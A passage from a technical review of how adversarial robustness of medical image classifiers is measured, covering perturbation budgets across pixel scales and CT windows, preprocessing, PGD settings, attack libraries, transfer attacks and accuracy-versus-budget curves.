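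The stretching gives ε a different size, in stored units, in every X-ray. An ε of 8/255 is about 125 stored units in an image whose stored values run from 0 to 4,000, and about 63 in one whose values run from 1,000 to 3,000. A single bright metal marker can widen an image's range and so increase ε, in stored units, for every other pixel. The mammogram conversion in *Reference-Guided Diffusion Inpainting For Multimodal Counterfactual Generation* (2025) instead takes the range from settings recorded in each DICOM file, so the size of ε in stored units depends on those settings.

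Copying the grey channel into three matters if the attack comes afterwards, because the attacker can then change each copy separately. This triples the number of values they can change and produces a slightly coloured X-ray, which a greyscale file cannot store.

Cropping removes part of any perturbation added before it. *A Heterogeneous Ensemble for Multi-Center COVID-19 Classification from Chest CT Scans* (2026) resizes each slice to 256 by 256 pixels and, for two of its networks, keeps the central 224 by 224 in validation. An attack on the larger image would put 23% of its altered pixels outside the crop. Under an ℓ∞ budget, this doesn't weaken the attack, since every remaining pixel can still change by the full ε. Under an ℓ2 budget, an attacker who doesn't know about the crop uses part of the budget on pixels that the crop removes.

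The same pipeline flips and rotates training images and varies their brightness and contrast. This augmentation does not change ε, but it does change the trained classifier. If only the defended classifier was trained with it, some of the defence's apparent benefit could come from the augmentation.

CT images also need windowing. Their values are in Hounsfield units (HU), a scale on which water is 0 and air is −1,000. The full range is too wide to show soft tissue clearly, so radiologists stretch a narrower range, called a *window*, from black to white and clip everything outside it. According to *Interpretable Auto Window Setting for Deep-Learning-Based CT Analysis* (2025), the great majority of medical networks also do better on windowed images. *The Large Cancer Assistant (LCA)* (2026), for example, clips CT values to between −1,000 and 400 HU, then rescales them linearly to between 0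 and 1. There is no standard window. *View it like a radiologist* (2023) notes that researchers use very different ranges for liver and tumour CT. *Random Window Augmentations for Deep Learning Robustness in CT* (2025) found that a narrow range suited to the task improved the outlining of liver tumours, which gives researchers good reason to use different windows for different tasks.

### What a budget of 0.03 can mean

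Let v be a CT value inside a window that starts at L and is W units wide. The conversion to the 0 to 1 scale and the normalisation are then

x = (v − L) / W and z = (x − μ) / σ

A change of ε in z changes x by σε and v by Wσε. The usual standard deviations, taken from ImageNet photographs, are 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225 for the three colour channels. If an attack applies ε = 0.03 after division by 0.225, the change on the 0 to 1 scale is 0.03 × 0.225 = 0.00675, or about 1.7/255. The table converts ε = 0.03 from four scales.

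| Scale to which ε = 0.03 applies | Change on the 0 to 1 scale | 8-bit grey levels | HU in a 400-unit window | HU in a 1,500-unit window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.03 | 7.65 | 12 | 45 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.015 | 3.8 | 6 | 22.5 |
| After division by 0.225 | 0.00675 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 10 |
| 0 to 255 | 0.0001 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

The first and third rows differ by a factor of more than four, and both are common. Writing the budget as a fraction of 255, as Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero do, at least makes the intended scale fairly clear.

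Normalisation can also spoil an attack if the attack program clips pixel values to the wrong range. On the normalised scale, the red channel runs from about −2.1 to 2.2. If the program still clips to between 0 and 1, it limits that channel to between 0.485 and 0.714 on the original scale and turns the black background of an X-ray mid-grey. Accuracy could then collapse at every perturbation budget, however small.

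Results from Bortsova and colleagues show how much a mistake about the scale would matter for medical images. They attacked classifiers of fundus photographs, chest X-rays and lymph node tissue with adversarial examples made on a second network, using six budgets from 0.01 to 0.06. Their pixels ran from −1 to 1, so their main budget of 0.02 is 0.01 on the 0 to 1 scale. Anyone who repeated the test with 0.02 on the 0 to 1 scale would be using the equivalent of 0.04 on their scale. The table gives the AUC at their budgets of 0.02 and 0.04.

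| Condition | Fundus | Chest X-ray | Lymph node tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.04, pixels of the perturbation shuffled | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| PGD, ε = 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| PGD, ε = 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.41 |

On tissue images, the mistake would lower the AUC under FGSM by 0.18, enough to make a baseline look far worse than an equally good new defence. On X-rays, it would lower the AUC by only 0.04. The shuffled perturbations contain the same pixel changes in random positions and do little harm, so most of the damage comes from the adversarial pattern rather than from noise.

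Bortsova and colleagues found that the same budget of 0.02 left a subtle but visible trace on X-rays and almost none on the other two kinds of image. They judged visibility themselves, by eye and with a similarity index, and recommend a blinded study with medical experts.

### Windows and the contrast of a lesion

In CT, the window width determines how large a perturbation budget is relative to the contrast of the object the classifier has to find. A budget of 8/255 is about 12.5 HU in a 400 HU window, 44 HU in the 1,400 HU window described above and 47 HU in a 1,500 HU window. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) attacked a network that looks for faint objects in scans of a plastic test block. The objects differ from their surroundings by 45 or 55 HU.

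With a 1,500 HU window and a budget of 8/255, an attacker could change every pixel of an object that differs from its background by 45 HU until it matched the background. "No object" would then be a correct description of the image, so the result would not be an adversarial example. With a 400 HU window, the same budget could remove at most 56% of the contrast, by moving the object and its background towards each other by 12.5 HU each. Balli and colleagues report that FGSM caused the network to misclassify up to 75% of images at intermediate budgets. Their ε applies to the normalised image, so comparing it with the 45 HU contrast requires knowing the range of values that the normalisation covered.

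If the attacker's limit is set in HU instead, the effect of the window reverses. A change of 12.5 HU is 8/255 of a 400-unit window but only about 2/255 of a 1,500-unit one, so a wider window weakens the attack that reaches the network. A classifier with a wide window could therefore look more robust than one with a narrower window under a budget in HU, but less robust under a budget in grey levels. No published experiment seems to vary the CT window under attack, so the size of this effect on robust accuracy is unknown.

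### Where the attack enters

An attacker can act at several points between scanner and classifier, and each has its own unit for ε.

| Point of attack | What ε measures | What the perturbation still has to pass through |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner measurements | Change in the measurements | Reconstruction of the image, then every later step |
| DICOM file | HU or stored units | Windowing, rounding, resizing, normalisation |
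| Saved 8-bit image | Whole grey levels | Resizing, normalisation |
| Resized image | Fraction of the 0 to 1 scale | Normalisation |
| Normalised input | Standard deviations | Nothing |

*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Low dose CT Recovery* (2024) applies the perturbation at the earliest of these points, to the measurements from which a network reconstructs the CT image. Its budgets of 0.01 and 0.025 therefore limit changes to the measurements rather than to pixels, although they look like pixel budgets.

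Suppose the scan is clipped to a window from −160 to 240 HU. Air around the patient, at −1,000 HU, becomes 0. An attacker who works on the clipped image can raise such a pixel to 8/255, which corresponds to −147.5 HU. Getting the same result by editing the original scan would require adding 852.5 HU, about 68 times the nominal 12.5 HU. An attacker limited to 12.5 HU on the original scan can't affect those pixels, because clipping removes the change. An attacker who works after clipping can therefore affect many more pixels, particularly in slices with a lot of air.

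Resizing an image to half its width and height can replace each block of four pixels with their average. If the attack has added ε to some pixels and subtracted it from others at random, the changes partly cancel, leaving an average change of size 0.375ε. An attacker who knows about the resizing can preserve the full change of ε by changing all four pixels in the same direction. If an attack on full-size images has little effect, the reason may therefore be that the attacker ignored the resizing.

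An attack can do more damage if the image is enlarged first. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) attacked detectors that flag images unlike the training data. The photographs were 32 by 32 pixels and the network took 384 by 384, so an attack after enlargement had 144 times as many pixels to change. Attacks limited to the original 32 by 32 pixels did less damage. The experiment isn't medical, but researchers face the same choice of whether to attack before or after enlargement when they enlarge a 28 by 28 medical image for a pretrained network.

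Ordinary image files store whole grey levels, so a perturbation computed with decimals must be converted before it is saved. Rounding to the nearest level erases any change smaller than half a level and enlarges some others. A budget of 0.006 is 1.53 grey levels, so an FGSM change of that size becomes 2 levels, 31% over the limit. If the software instead drops the decimals from the pixel values, the same change becomes an increase of one level or a decrease of two, and the whole image gets slightly darker. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) notes that some papers do not mention whether they rounded.

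Experiments on rounding seem to exist only for non-medical images. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) found that rounding rarely matters for FGSM at ε = 0.1 but can't be ignored for attacks that make much smaller changes. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) ran the same attacks with and without rounding. Attacks that stop just across the decision boundary failed more often with rounding, because it can push the image back. An attacker can offset some of this effect by rounding each pixel in the direction that helps the attack, as *DMS* (2024) proposes. Two papers that both saved their images may therefore have saved attacks of different strength.

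The only experiment here that directly measures the effect of ignoring preprocessing comes from particle physics. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) attacked a classifier of sensor signals without accounting for its normalisation or padding, then ran the resulting examples through the full pipeline. The robust accuracies from the attack software were 9 to 23 percentage points too low. Many of its examples stopped working in the full pipeline or broke the rules on permitted changes. An unrealistic model of the perturbation widened the gap to about 70 points. If a team tested a baseline in this way but tested its own defence through the full pipeline, the baseline would look much weaker than it is.

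A paper that reports only "PGD, ε = 0.03" doesn't specify which of the four scales in the earlier table it uses, whether the perturbation was applied before or after resizing, or whether the images were saved or kept in memory. That leaves 16 possible readings. Another team can choose a plausible one, but can't reproduce the experiment exactly without the code.

### Image size

Image size matters most when papers use different norms. If every one of n values changes by ε, the ℓ2 size of the change is

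‖δ‖₂ = ε√n

An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows a maximum ℓ2 perturbation of 0.88 for a 28 by 28 grey image and 12.2 for a 224 by 224 colour image. MedMNIST comes in both sizes, and in 64 and 128 pixels, as *Rethinking Foundation Models for Medical Image Classification through a Benchmark Study* (2025) describes, so the image size can't be inferred from the dataset's name. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly allows a change of 4.6 grey levels per pixel on the small image but only a third of a level per channel on the large one.

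Even on images of one size, which of two attacks counts as larger can depend on the measure. *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound* compares two attacks on 256 by 256 images. The attack on the pixels, which imitates ultrasound speckle, is three times as large in ℓ∞ as the attack on the image's frequencies (0.27 against 0.09), but the two are close in ℓ2 (5.9 against 5.0). By structural similarity, where 1 means identical images, the speckle attack is less conspicuous, at 0.94 against 0.82.

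Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) carried out the most thorough experiment on image size in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, again with non-medical images. They shrank the same pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels square and trained separate networks at each size. The three datasets were vegetable seeds, food, and synthetic images that the network had to trace to the AI system that made them. With four networks and four kinds of training or defence, they trained 192 models in total. For each model, they found the mean squared change per pixel (MSE) that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

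As images grew from 64 to 400 pixels per side, the MSE needed to attack the most robust model at each size fell by a factor of about 6 on food images and over 20 on synthetic images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that larger images are easier to attack. But the ℓ2 size of the whole change is √(n × MSE), where n is the number of pixel values, and n grew by a factor of 39. The table gives their results in both measures.

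| Dataset | Typical change per pixel, 64 → 400 pixels (grey levels) | ℓ2 size of the whole change, 64 → 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 → 1.7 | 2.9 → 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5 → 1.9 | 2.0 → 5.2 |
| Synthetic images | 2.2 → 0.4 | 0.9 → 1.2 |

The attacker needs less change per pixel on the larger images but more change in total, so the larger images would look harder to attack under a fixed ℓ2 budget. On the synthetic images, the typical change at 400 pixels is below half a grey level, so rounding to 8 bits would erase much of it.

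Image size also affected how the defences ranked. On the synthetic images at 64 pixels, a ResNet-50 with adversarial training withstood 2.6 times the MSE that one with JPEG compression did. At 400 pixels, the JPEG version withstood 1.8 times as much as the adversarially trained one. The order also reversed for two of the other three networks. On the food photographs, adversarial training stayed ahead of JPEG for all four networks at both sizes. Papers that test at 64 and 400 pixels could therefore rank the same two defences differently.

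Some theory supports the trend per pixel. To a first approximation, an ℓ∞ change of ε can raise the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for many standard networks before training, this sum grows as the square root of the number of inputs. Going from 28 by 28 to 224 by 224 pixels would therefore multiply the sum by eight. Training can change this scaling, but *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) also found that vulnerability rose with image size in trained networks that distinguished dogs from churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels. Medical images may behave differently if the sign of disease is a fine detail that disappears when the image shrinks. MedMNIST's four image sizes would make this fairly easy to test.

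### When preprocessing is the defence

Resizing and windowing belong to the task, since a classifier needs them whether or not anybody attacks it. Blurring or compressing an image to remove a perturbation is a defence. The difference decides what a fair test has to hold fixed. Let T be the task's preprocessing and f the classifier, so that the undefended system computes f(T(x)). A preprocessing defence ψ turns this into f(ψ(T(x))). Dong and colleagues define the aim of such a defence, for images that have already gone through T, as

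min over ψ of E[ L(f(ψ(x + δ)), y) + λ L(f(ψ(x)), y) ]

The first term is the loss on attacked images, and the second is the loss on clean images, weighted by λ. The classifier f stays the same.

Any comparison of two defences must use the same T and the same point of entry for the attack. If a new defence is tested on 128-pixel images and its baseline on 224-pixel images, the difference in size may explain part of the result. To measure a preprocessing defence, a team should also keep the weights of f fixed and add only ψ. If T differs between the undefended and defended classifiers, the measured recovery combines the effect of ψ with the effect of changing T.

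The ultrasound study clearly separates the preprocessing, T, from the defence, ψ. T shrinks each frame from 802 by 1,054 to 256 by 256 pixels and scales pixel values to between 0 and 1. The simplest ψ is a slight blur (a Gaussian with a standard deviation of one pixel) followed by a filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood. The network's weights never change, and every defence receives the same attacked images. Under the speckle attack, this defence raised the overlap score, DSC, from 0.47 to 0.57. The gain was measured only against an attacker who did not know about the defence.

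On clean images, the filter lowered the DSC by 0.003, which the study calls negligible. But precision fell from 0.81 to 0.76 while recall rose from 0.76 to 0.81, so the network was drawing larger outlines. Although the two changes cancel out in the DSC, they might matter to a clinician who measures a nodule's growth.

JPEG compression is harder to test on its own because researchers often retrain the classifier on compressed images. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) trained nine such classifiers on photographs, for JPEG qualities from 100 down to 20. Compression alone made the original classifier less accurate on clean images, and retraining improved its accuracy on compressed ones. If a paper reports only the retrained classifier with compression, readers can't tell which of the two changes helped. They could if it reported four results, for the original and the retrained classifier, each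 with and without compression at test time.

Compression quality settings can have opposite meanings in different papers. In *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, a higher quality number means less compression, as in most software. *CASCADENCE*, on a defence for models that several institutions train together, defines its quality factor as the share of the file size saved, so a higher number means more compression. Somebody who copied a quality of 0.9 from the *CASCADENCE* convention into the usual one would turn a harsh defence into a mild one.

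Whether such defences work depends heavily on the size of the perturbation. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) found that compression often undid small FGSM perturbations of photographs but not larger ones. *Adversarial example defense based on image reconstruction* found the same pattern for reducing the number of grey levels, on digits, clothing and small colour photographs. If a defence keeps only 16 grey levels, each covers a band of 16 of the original 256, and a larger perturbation is more likely to move a pixel into the next band. A perturbation of ε = 0.03 changes a pixel by 7.65 of the original levels if it is applied before normalisation, but by only 1.7 if it is applied after. If pixel values are evenly spread, the larger change moves a pixel into the next band about 48% of the time and the smaller one about 11%. A team that applied the perturbation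 after normalisation could therefore report an excellent defence, while a team that applied it before could report a poor one using the same defence code.

The settings of ψ also depend on T. In the ultrasound study, one pixel of the shrunken image covers about three by four pixels of the original, so a one-pixel blur removes detail several original pixels wide. The same filter on 512 by 512 images would blur half as much tissue in each direction, so researchers using that size would have to double the blur to test the same defence.

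## Experiments that change the attack

Two teams can attack the same images at the same point in the pipeline, with the same ε on the same pixel scale, and still run attacks of very different strength. If a paper reports only "PGD, ε = 8/255", a reader doesn't know the step size, number of steps, starting point, number of restarts, loss or stopping rule, or whether the attack used the true label. A poor choice of any of these can make the attack miss adversarial examples, and the paper then reports a robust accuracy that is too high.

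### The settings of PGD

An attack that takes N steps of size α can change a pixel by at most Nα. If Nα is less than ε, the attack can't reach the largest change that ε allows. For example, ten steps of 1/255 can change a pixel by only 10/255, even when ε is 16/255. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), which used cybersecurity data, PGD with a step size of 0.01 was weaker than the single-step FGSM. PGD became stronger as the step size grew, and overtook FGSM at 0.05.

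Steps can also be too large, making the attack jump over the best points. *ME-Net* (2019) found that smaller steps, such as 2/255, made PGD stronger on small photographs. Its attack took 100 steps, enough for even small ones to cross any usual budget many times. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) compared step sizes from ε down to ε/75 over 150 steps. On average, ε/10 worked best in the ℓ∞ norm and ε/2 in the ℓ1 norm, so a good setting for one norm may be poor for another.

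The PGD versions in AutoAttack start with a step size of 2ε. They halve it if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and then continue from the best point so far. Croce and Hein compared this method with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 models. With the cross-entropy loss, it beat the best of the six on 32 models. Most of the exceptions were defences that hide the gradient, where the large fixed step of 2ε did best.

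A reported step size is also hard to interpret without the update rule. Some versions of PGD use the raw gradient instead of its sign, and the raw gradient is tiny, so they need much larger step sizes. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) searched step sizes from 0.2ε to 2ε for the sign and from 1 to 30,000 or more for the raw gradient.

Running an attack for more steps strengthens it only up to a point. In *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023), going from 100 to 1,000 steps lowered robust accuracy only marginally. But the number of steps can affect which of two attacks looks stronger. In one test in *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024), ReACG was stronger than a related attack, ACG, with up to about 200 steps, but weaker with 400 or more.

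PGD can start from the original image or from a random point within the budget. A restart repeats the attack from a new random point, and an image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly in every run. Adding restarts can therefore lower robust accuracy but not raise it, provided each run keeps its full number of steps. Going from 5 to 20 restarts lowered it by about 0.2 percentage points in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), but restarts lowered it by a few points in *ME-Net*.

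Restarts are harder to interpret when the defence is random. If such a defence classifies an image correctly 98% of the time, it has only a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of being right in all of 20 independent runs, even if the attack does nothing. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* avoided this by using the same set of random noise values throughout each attack.

The loss can matter more than the restarts. In Croce and Hein's comparison, the fixed-step version that was most often strongest left an average accuracy of 54.8% with the cross-entropy loss. It left only 50.4% with the CW loss, which is the highest wrong output minus the right one. With two classes, the difference between the losses nearly disappears. If m is the right output minus the wrong one, then

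cross-entropy = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) and CW loss = −m

Both losses rise as m falls, so their gradients have the same sign at every pixel and the two attacks take the same steps. The steps differ only if the classifier is so confident that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. In a four-class OCT task, the attacks may take different steps even without this rounding.

Some attack programs stop as soon as the network's prediction changes, while others use every step. Stopping early doesn't change white-box accuracy, but it produces images that barely fool the attacked network and may not fool another. Some programs also return the last image they tried instead of the most damaging one.

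The label an attack uses affects the results on images that the classifier already gets wrong. An attack that lacks the true labels may push each image away from the classifier's prediction. Suppose a two-class classifier gets 90 of 100 X-rays right and the attack changes every prediction. Accuracy is then 10%, because the attack has corrected the ten mistakes. An attack that used the true labels would have left those ten predictions unchanged, and accuracy would be zero.

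*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) recommends tuning the loss, step size and update rule with a single run, then adding as many restarts as the computer can handle. Two teams that both did this would probably get similar results on an ordinary adversarially trained classifier, so not every PGD result is doubtful. A comparison is most likely to mislead when a team tunes the attack on one defence and uses default settings on the other.

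### AttackBench and software libraries

Many researchers take PGD from a software library, so the library's default settings become part of the experiment. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six libraries and from the attacks' original code. It ran them against five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, with and without defences. Almost all implementations kept their default settings. Each could make at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting both forward passes (which compute the output) and backward passes (which compute the gradient). AttackBench saved the best adversarial example from each run, even if the implementation returned a worse one.

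The comparison covers all budgets at once. For each image, AttackBench records the smallest perturbation with which the attack succeeded. Some attacks search for this directly. For an attack that needs a fixed ε, such as PGD, the benchmark doubles or halves ε until it has bracketed the smallest successful value, then narrows the gap. These distances give a curve of accuracy against ε. If Aᵢ is the area under the curve for attack i, A* the area when every image counts at the smallest distance that any attack found, ρ the clean accuracy and ε₀ the budget at which the A* curve reaches zero, then

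optimality = (ρε₀ − Aᵢ) / (ρε₀ − A*)

An attack that never succeeds scores 0, and one that matches the best known result on every image scores 1. For example, with ρ = 0.9 and ε₀ = 8 grey levels, the rectangle's area ρε₀ is 7.2. If A* is 2.2 and Aᵢ is 3.2, the optimality is (7.2 − 3.2)/(7.2 − 2.2) = 0.8.

The table gives the optimality, in per cent, of ℓ∞ PGD from five libraries on the CIFAR-10 models.

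| Model | AdvLib | Foolbox | TorchAttacks | DeepRobust | ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.9 | 95.4 | 88.6 | 86.0 | 77.4 |
| Certified defence | 94.2 | 93.4 | 94.5 | 94.7 | 95.0 |
| Adversarial training aimed at unseen attacks | 97.3 | 96.5 | 85.1 | 85.4 | 85.3 |
| Defence that hides gradients | 81.9 | 76.0 | 80.9 | 81.7 | 86.6 |
| Adversarial training with data augmentation | 95.9 | 94.6 | 97.8 | 97.9 | 96.8 |

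No library is best in every case. ART's PGD is the weakest on the undefended model and the strongest on the one that hides gradients. Changing only the library could therefore make a defence look better or worse relative to its baseline. The differences are larger in the ℓ2 norm, where AdvLib's PGD scored 29.4% and TorchAttacks' scored 94.9% on the model in the last row.

Cinà and colleagues traced some of the differences to particular settings. On CIFAR-10 in the ℓ1 norm, Auto-PGD (the self-adjusting PGD in AutoAttack) scored 90.9% in its original code and about 26% in ART, which makes five random starts by default instead of one. The extra starts used up the allowed passes before the search could reach smaller perturbation budgets. In an ordinary test at a single ε with no limit on passes, five starts would make the attack stronger, so this result doesn't show that ART's version is always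 weak. On ImageNet in the ℓ∞ norm, Auto-PGD scored 97.0% in AdvLib and 39.1% in the original code, which used a different loss.

Batch size, the number of images processed together, could affect whether an attack ran properly. With batches of 128, TorchAttacks' Auto-PGD typically made one forward pass and no backward pass. Its success rate on the undefended model was 5.2%, presumably from images the network already got wrong. With one image at a time, it was 100%. The printed optimality of the failed run is 66%, although by definition it should be close to zero. The scores of attacks with low success rates are therefore unreliable, but this doesn't affect the table above, where every attack succeeded on at least 99% of images.

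AttackBench contains no medical images, and optimality can't be converted into robust accuracy at a given ε. Even so, a medical paper should name the library, its version and any settings the team changed.

### Black-box tests and the choice of surrogate

The result of a transfer attack depends on how similar the attacker's substitute network, the *surrogate*, is to the *target*. Bortsova and colleagues tested this on three tasks: finding diabetic eye disease that needs referral in 88,702 fundus photographs, labelling 14 diseases in 112,120 chest X-rays, and detecting cancer in 327,680 patches of lymph node tissue. They used two architectures, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121. The attacker could not query the target.

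The first experiment varied the networks' starting weights, which were either pretrained on ImageNet photographs or random. Both kinds of network then trained on the same medical images. The table gives the target's AUC at the study's main budget of 0.02 (on a pixel scale of −1 to 1), averaged over FGSM and PGD and over the two architectures. The figure before the slash is for a surrogate with the target's architecture, and the figure after it is for one with the other architecture.

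| Target | Surrogate | Fundus | Chest X-ray | Lymph node tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | No attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Pretrained | Pretrained | 0.00 / 0.24 | 0.31 / 0.50 | 0.61 / 0.75 |
| Pretrained | Random | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.55 / 0.59 | 0.71 / 0.75 |
| Random | No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random | Pretrained | 0.63 / 0.71 | 0.63 / 0.65 | 0.60 / 0.69 |
| Random | Random | 0.44 / 0.55 | 0.48 / 0.64 | 0.41 / 0.71 |

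The pretrained fundus classifiers scored from 0.00 to 0.86, depending only on the surrogate. The choice of surrogate also changes which kind of target looks more robust. Among fundus classifiers of the same architecture, the randomly initialised target scored 0.63 and the pretrained target 0.00 when the attacks came from a pretrained surrogate. When the attacks came from a randomly initialised surrogate, the pretrained target scored 0.80 and the randomly initialised target 0.44.

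Bortsova and colleagues suggest that pretrained networks keep some features from ImageNet, which brings their decision boundaries closer together. They note that pretraining improved clean AUC most on fundus images, where attacks between pretrained networks also transferred best. On tissue images, pretraining did not improve clean AUC, and attacks transferred better between randomly initialised networks. The explanation is plausible, but a pattern across three datasets is weak evidence for it.

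They then gave the surrogate different training images. All the networks in the next table started from random weights.

| Surrogate's training images | Fundus | Chest X-ray | Lymph node tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the target's | 0.44 / 0.55 | 0.48 / 0.64 | 0.41 / 0.71 |
| Different, about as many | 0.56 / 0.66 | 0.56 / 0.65 | 0.67 / 0.74 |
| Different, half as many | 0.75 / 0.80 | 0.59 / 0.69 | 0.65 / 0.71 |

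The new images came from the same collection but from different patients. On tissue, this change alone raised the target's AUC from 0.41 to 0.67. With a surrogate of the other architecture, the same change raised it only from 0.71 to 0.74. The effects of data and architecture therefore don't add up, so nobody could correct a copied black-box figure by adjusting it by a fixed amount for each difference.

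A target can also look robust because it has learned little. When the target started from random weights and had only a tenth of the usual training data, the attack lowered its AUC on fundus images from 0.61 to 0.60. With the same small training set, a pretrained target's AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.13.

Black-box figures are comparable only if each paper states the surrogate's architecture, starting weights and training data, and how far that data overlaps with the target's. Each paper must also state whether the attacker could query the target and how often, the attack settings, and the result on clean images. A test of a defence also needs a control, because retraining a classifier with a defence makes it less like the surrogate, and this alone may weaken a transfer attack. To measure this effect, a team can retrain the classifier without the defence, from new random weights, and attack it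 using the same surrogate.

### The 2026 study of attack transfer

Curl and colleagues ran a much larger set of transfer experiments on tissue, skin, retinal and chest X-ray images. They used four convolutional networks (CNNs), which build up an image from small neighbourhoods, and three vision transformers (ViTs), which relate distant parts of an image to each other. Each network served as the surrogate for all the networks in its family. They tested seven attacks at five budgets from 2/255 to 32/255, for a total of 3,500 combinations.

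White-box attack success averaged 91.5% for FGSM and at least 97.7% for the iterative attacks that used a single surrogate. In black-box tests, each of these attacks averaged between 80.5% and 81.4%, so their ranking in one setting does little to predict their ranking in the other. The ViTs were easier to fool, with black-box success of 91% to 93% between ViTs and 72% to 82% between CNNs. On CheXpert X-rays, black-box success averaged 53% for the CNNs and 100% for the ViTs.

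An ensemble attack, which combines gradients from several networks, did far better in black-box tests, with 92.3% success. But it used all the surrogates in the family, and the targets were those same networks. If the attack included the target's own gradient, the test was not black-box. That would also explain why its white-box success rate was almost the same, at 93.4%.

The study's main finding is that attack success rate had almost no correlation with the size or visibility of the perturbation. Across all combinations, its correlation was 0.03 with the ℓ2 size, −0.04 with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) and −0.11 with structural similarity. The last three measures were closely related to each other. For two of them, this follows from the definitions. If an image has n values between 0 and 1, then

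PSNR = 10 log₁₀(n) − 20 log₁₀(‖δ‖₂)

All images were the same size, so ranking perturbations by PSNR must give the exact reverse of ranking them by ℓ2 size. The study reports the expected rank correlation of −1.

Attack success barely changed as the budget ε grew sixteenfold. Black-box success rose only from 75.5% to 79.0% on CNNs and stayed between 91.4% and 92.8% on ViTs. A flat result is unsurprising in white-box tests, since Ma and colleagues' undefended medical classifiers had already failed at 1/255. But black-box success should depend on ε. In Bortsova and colleagues' FGSM transfer tests, AUC on tissue images fell from 0.70 to 0.33 as the budget rose from 0.01 to 0.06.

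A likely reason is that the networks were already wrong before the attack. Curl and colleagues used networks with ImageNet weights "without fine-tuning", meaning the networks were never trained on the medical tasks and had not learned to tell one skin disease from another. Since the study counts every wrong answer as a successful attack, its success rate would be high even at ε = 0. It reports no clean accuracies that could rule this out. It also says that the iterative attacks used ten steps but doesn't give the step size. It describes RetinaMNIST, a set of colour fundus photographs, as greyscale OCT scans.

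Larger perturbations may therefore be more dangerous to a working medical classifier, despite the flat results. The recommendation to report several measures is still sound, because an attack success rate of 90% could come from changes that nobody can see or from obvious ones.

### Accuracy over a range of budgets

A curve of accuracy against the perturbation budget ε contains more information than a result at one budget. Let d(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier wrong on image x, with d(x) = 0 if it is already wrong. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of images for which d(x) is greater than ε. The curve starts at clean accuracy and cannot rise, because a larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does. With pixels from 0 to 1, a budget of 1 lets the attacker replace the X-ray with any other image, so accuracy must reach zero unless the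 classifier gives every image the same label.

Raising ε is a simple check on a white-box evaluation. If measured accuracy rises with ε, or levels off well above zero at very large budgets, the attack is missing adversarial examples that exist. The flat accuracies in Ashraf and colleagues' study and the rising k = 1 scores in Ghamizi and colleagues' fail this check. So does DeepRobust's ℓ2 PGD in AttackBench. With no limit on ε, it succeeded on only 9.5% of images against one adversarially trained model, while the versions in four other libraries succeeded on at least 99.9%. Under a transfer attack, accuracy may level off even when the code is correct, because the surrogate's gradient may point in a poor direction for the target.

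A weak attack can still pass this check. FGSM eventually fooled the undefended CIFAR-10 model on 99.8% of images, but its optimality was only 56% because it needed much larger changes than the best attacks. Bortsova and colleagues list another check, which is that an iterative attack should do better than a single-step one in a white-box test. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a stricter test, which slightly modifies the defended network so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example within the budget. An attack that fails to find these examples will probably overestimate the robustness of the unmodified defence too.

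Even when the attacks work, the choice of ε can change which model ranks higher. In Bortsova and colleagues' FGSM tests, chest X-ray classifiers had a lower AUC than tissue classifiers at ε = 0.01 (0.61 against 0.70) but a higher one at 0.03 (0.52 against 0.45). The order also reversed under PGD. The same can happen with two defences, as in this invented example, where both face the same attack on the same images.

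| Defence | Clean accuracy | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 80% | 58% | 20% |
| B | 84% | 74% | 62% | 40% |

A's designers could truthfully report a 6-point lead at 2/255, and B's designers a 20-point lead at 8/255. Averaging over the curve doesn't settle which defence is better, because the answer depends on the range chosen. If straight lines join the points, A has the higher average over the range up to 4/255 (77.5% against 73.5%), but B has the higher average over the range up to 8/255 (62.3% against 58.3%). *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) adds that the area under the curve depends on clean accuracy, so it doesn't fairly compare models whose clean accuracy differs.

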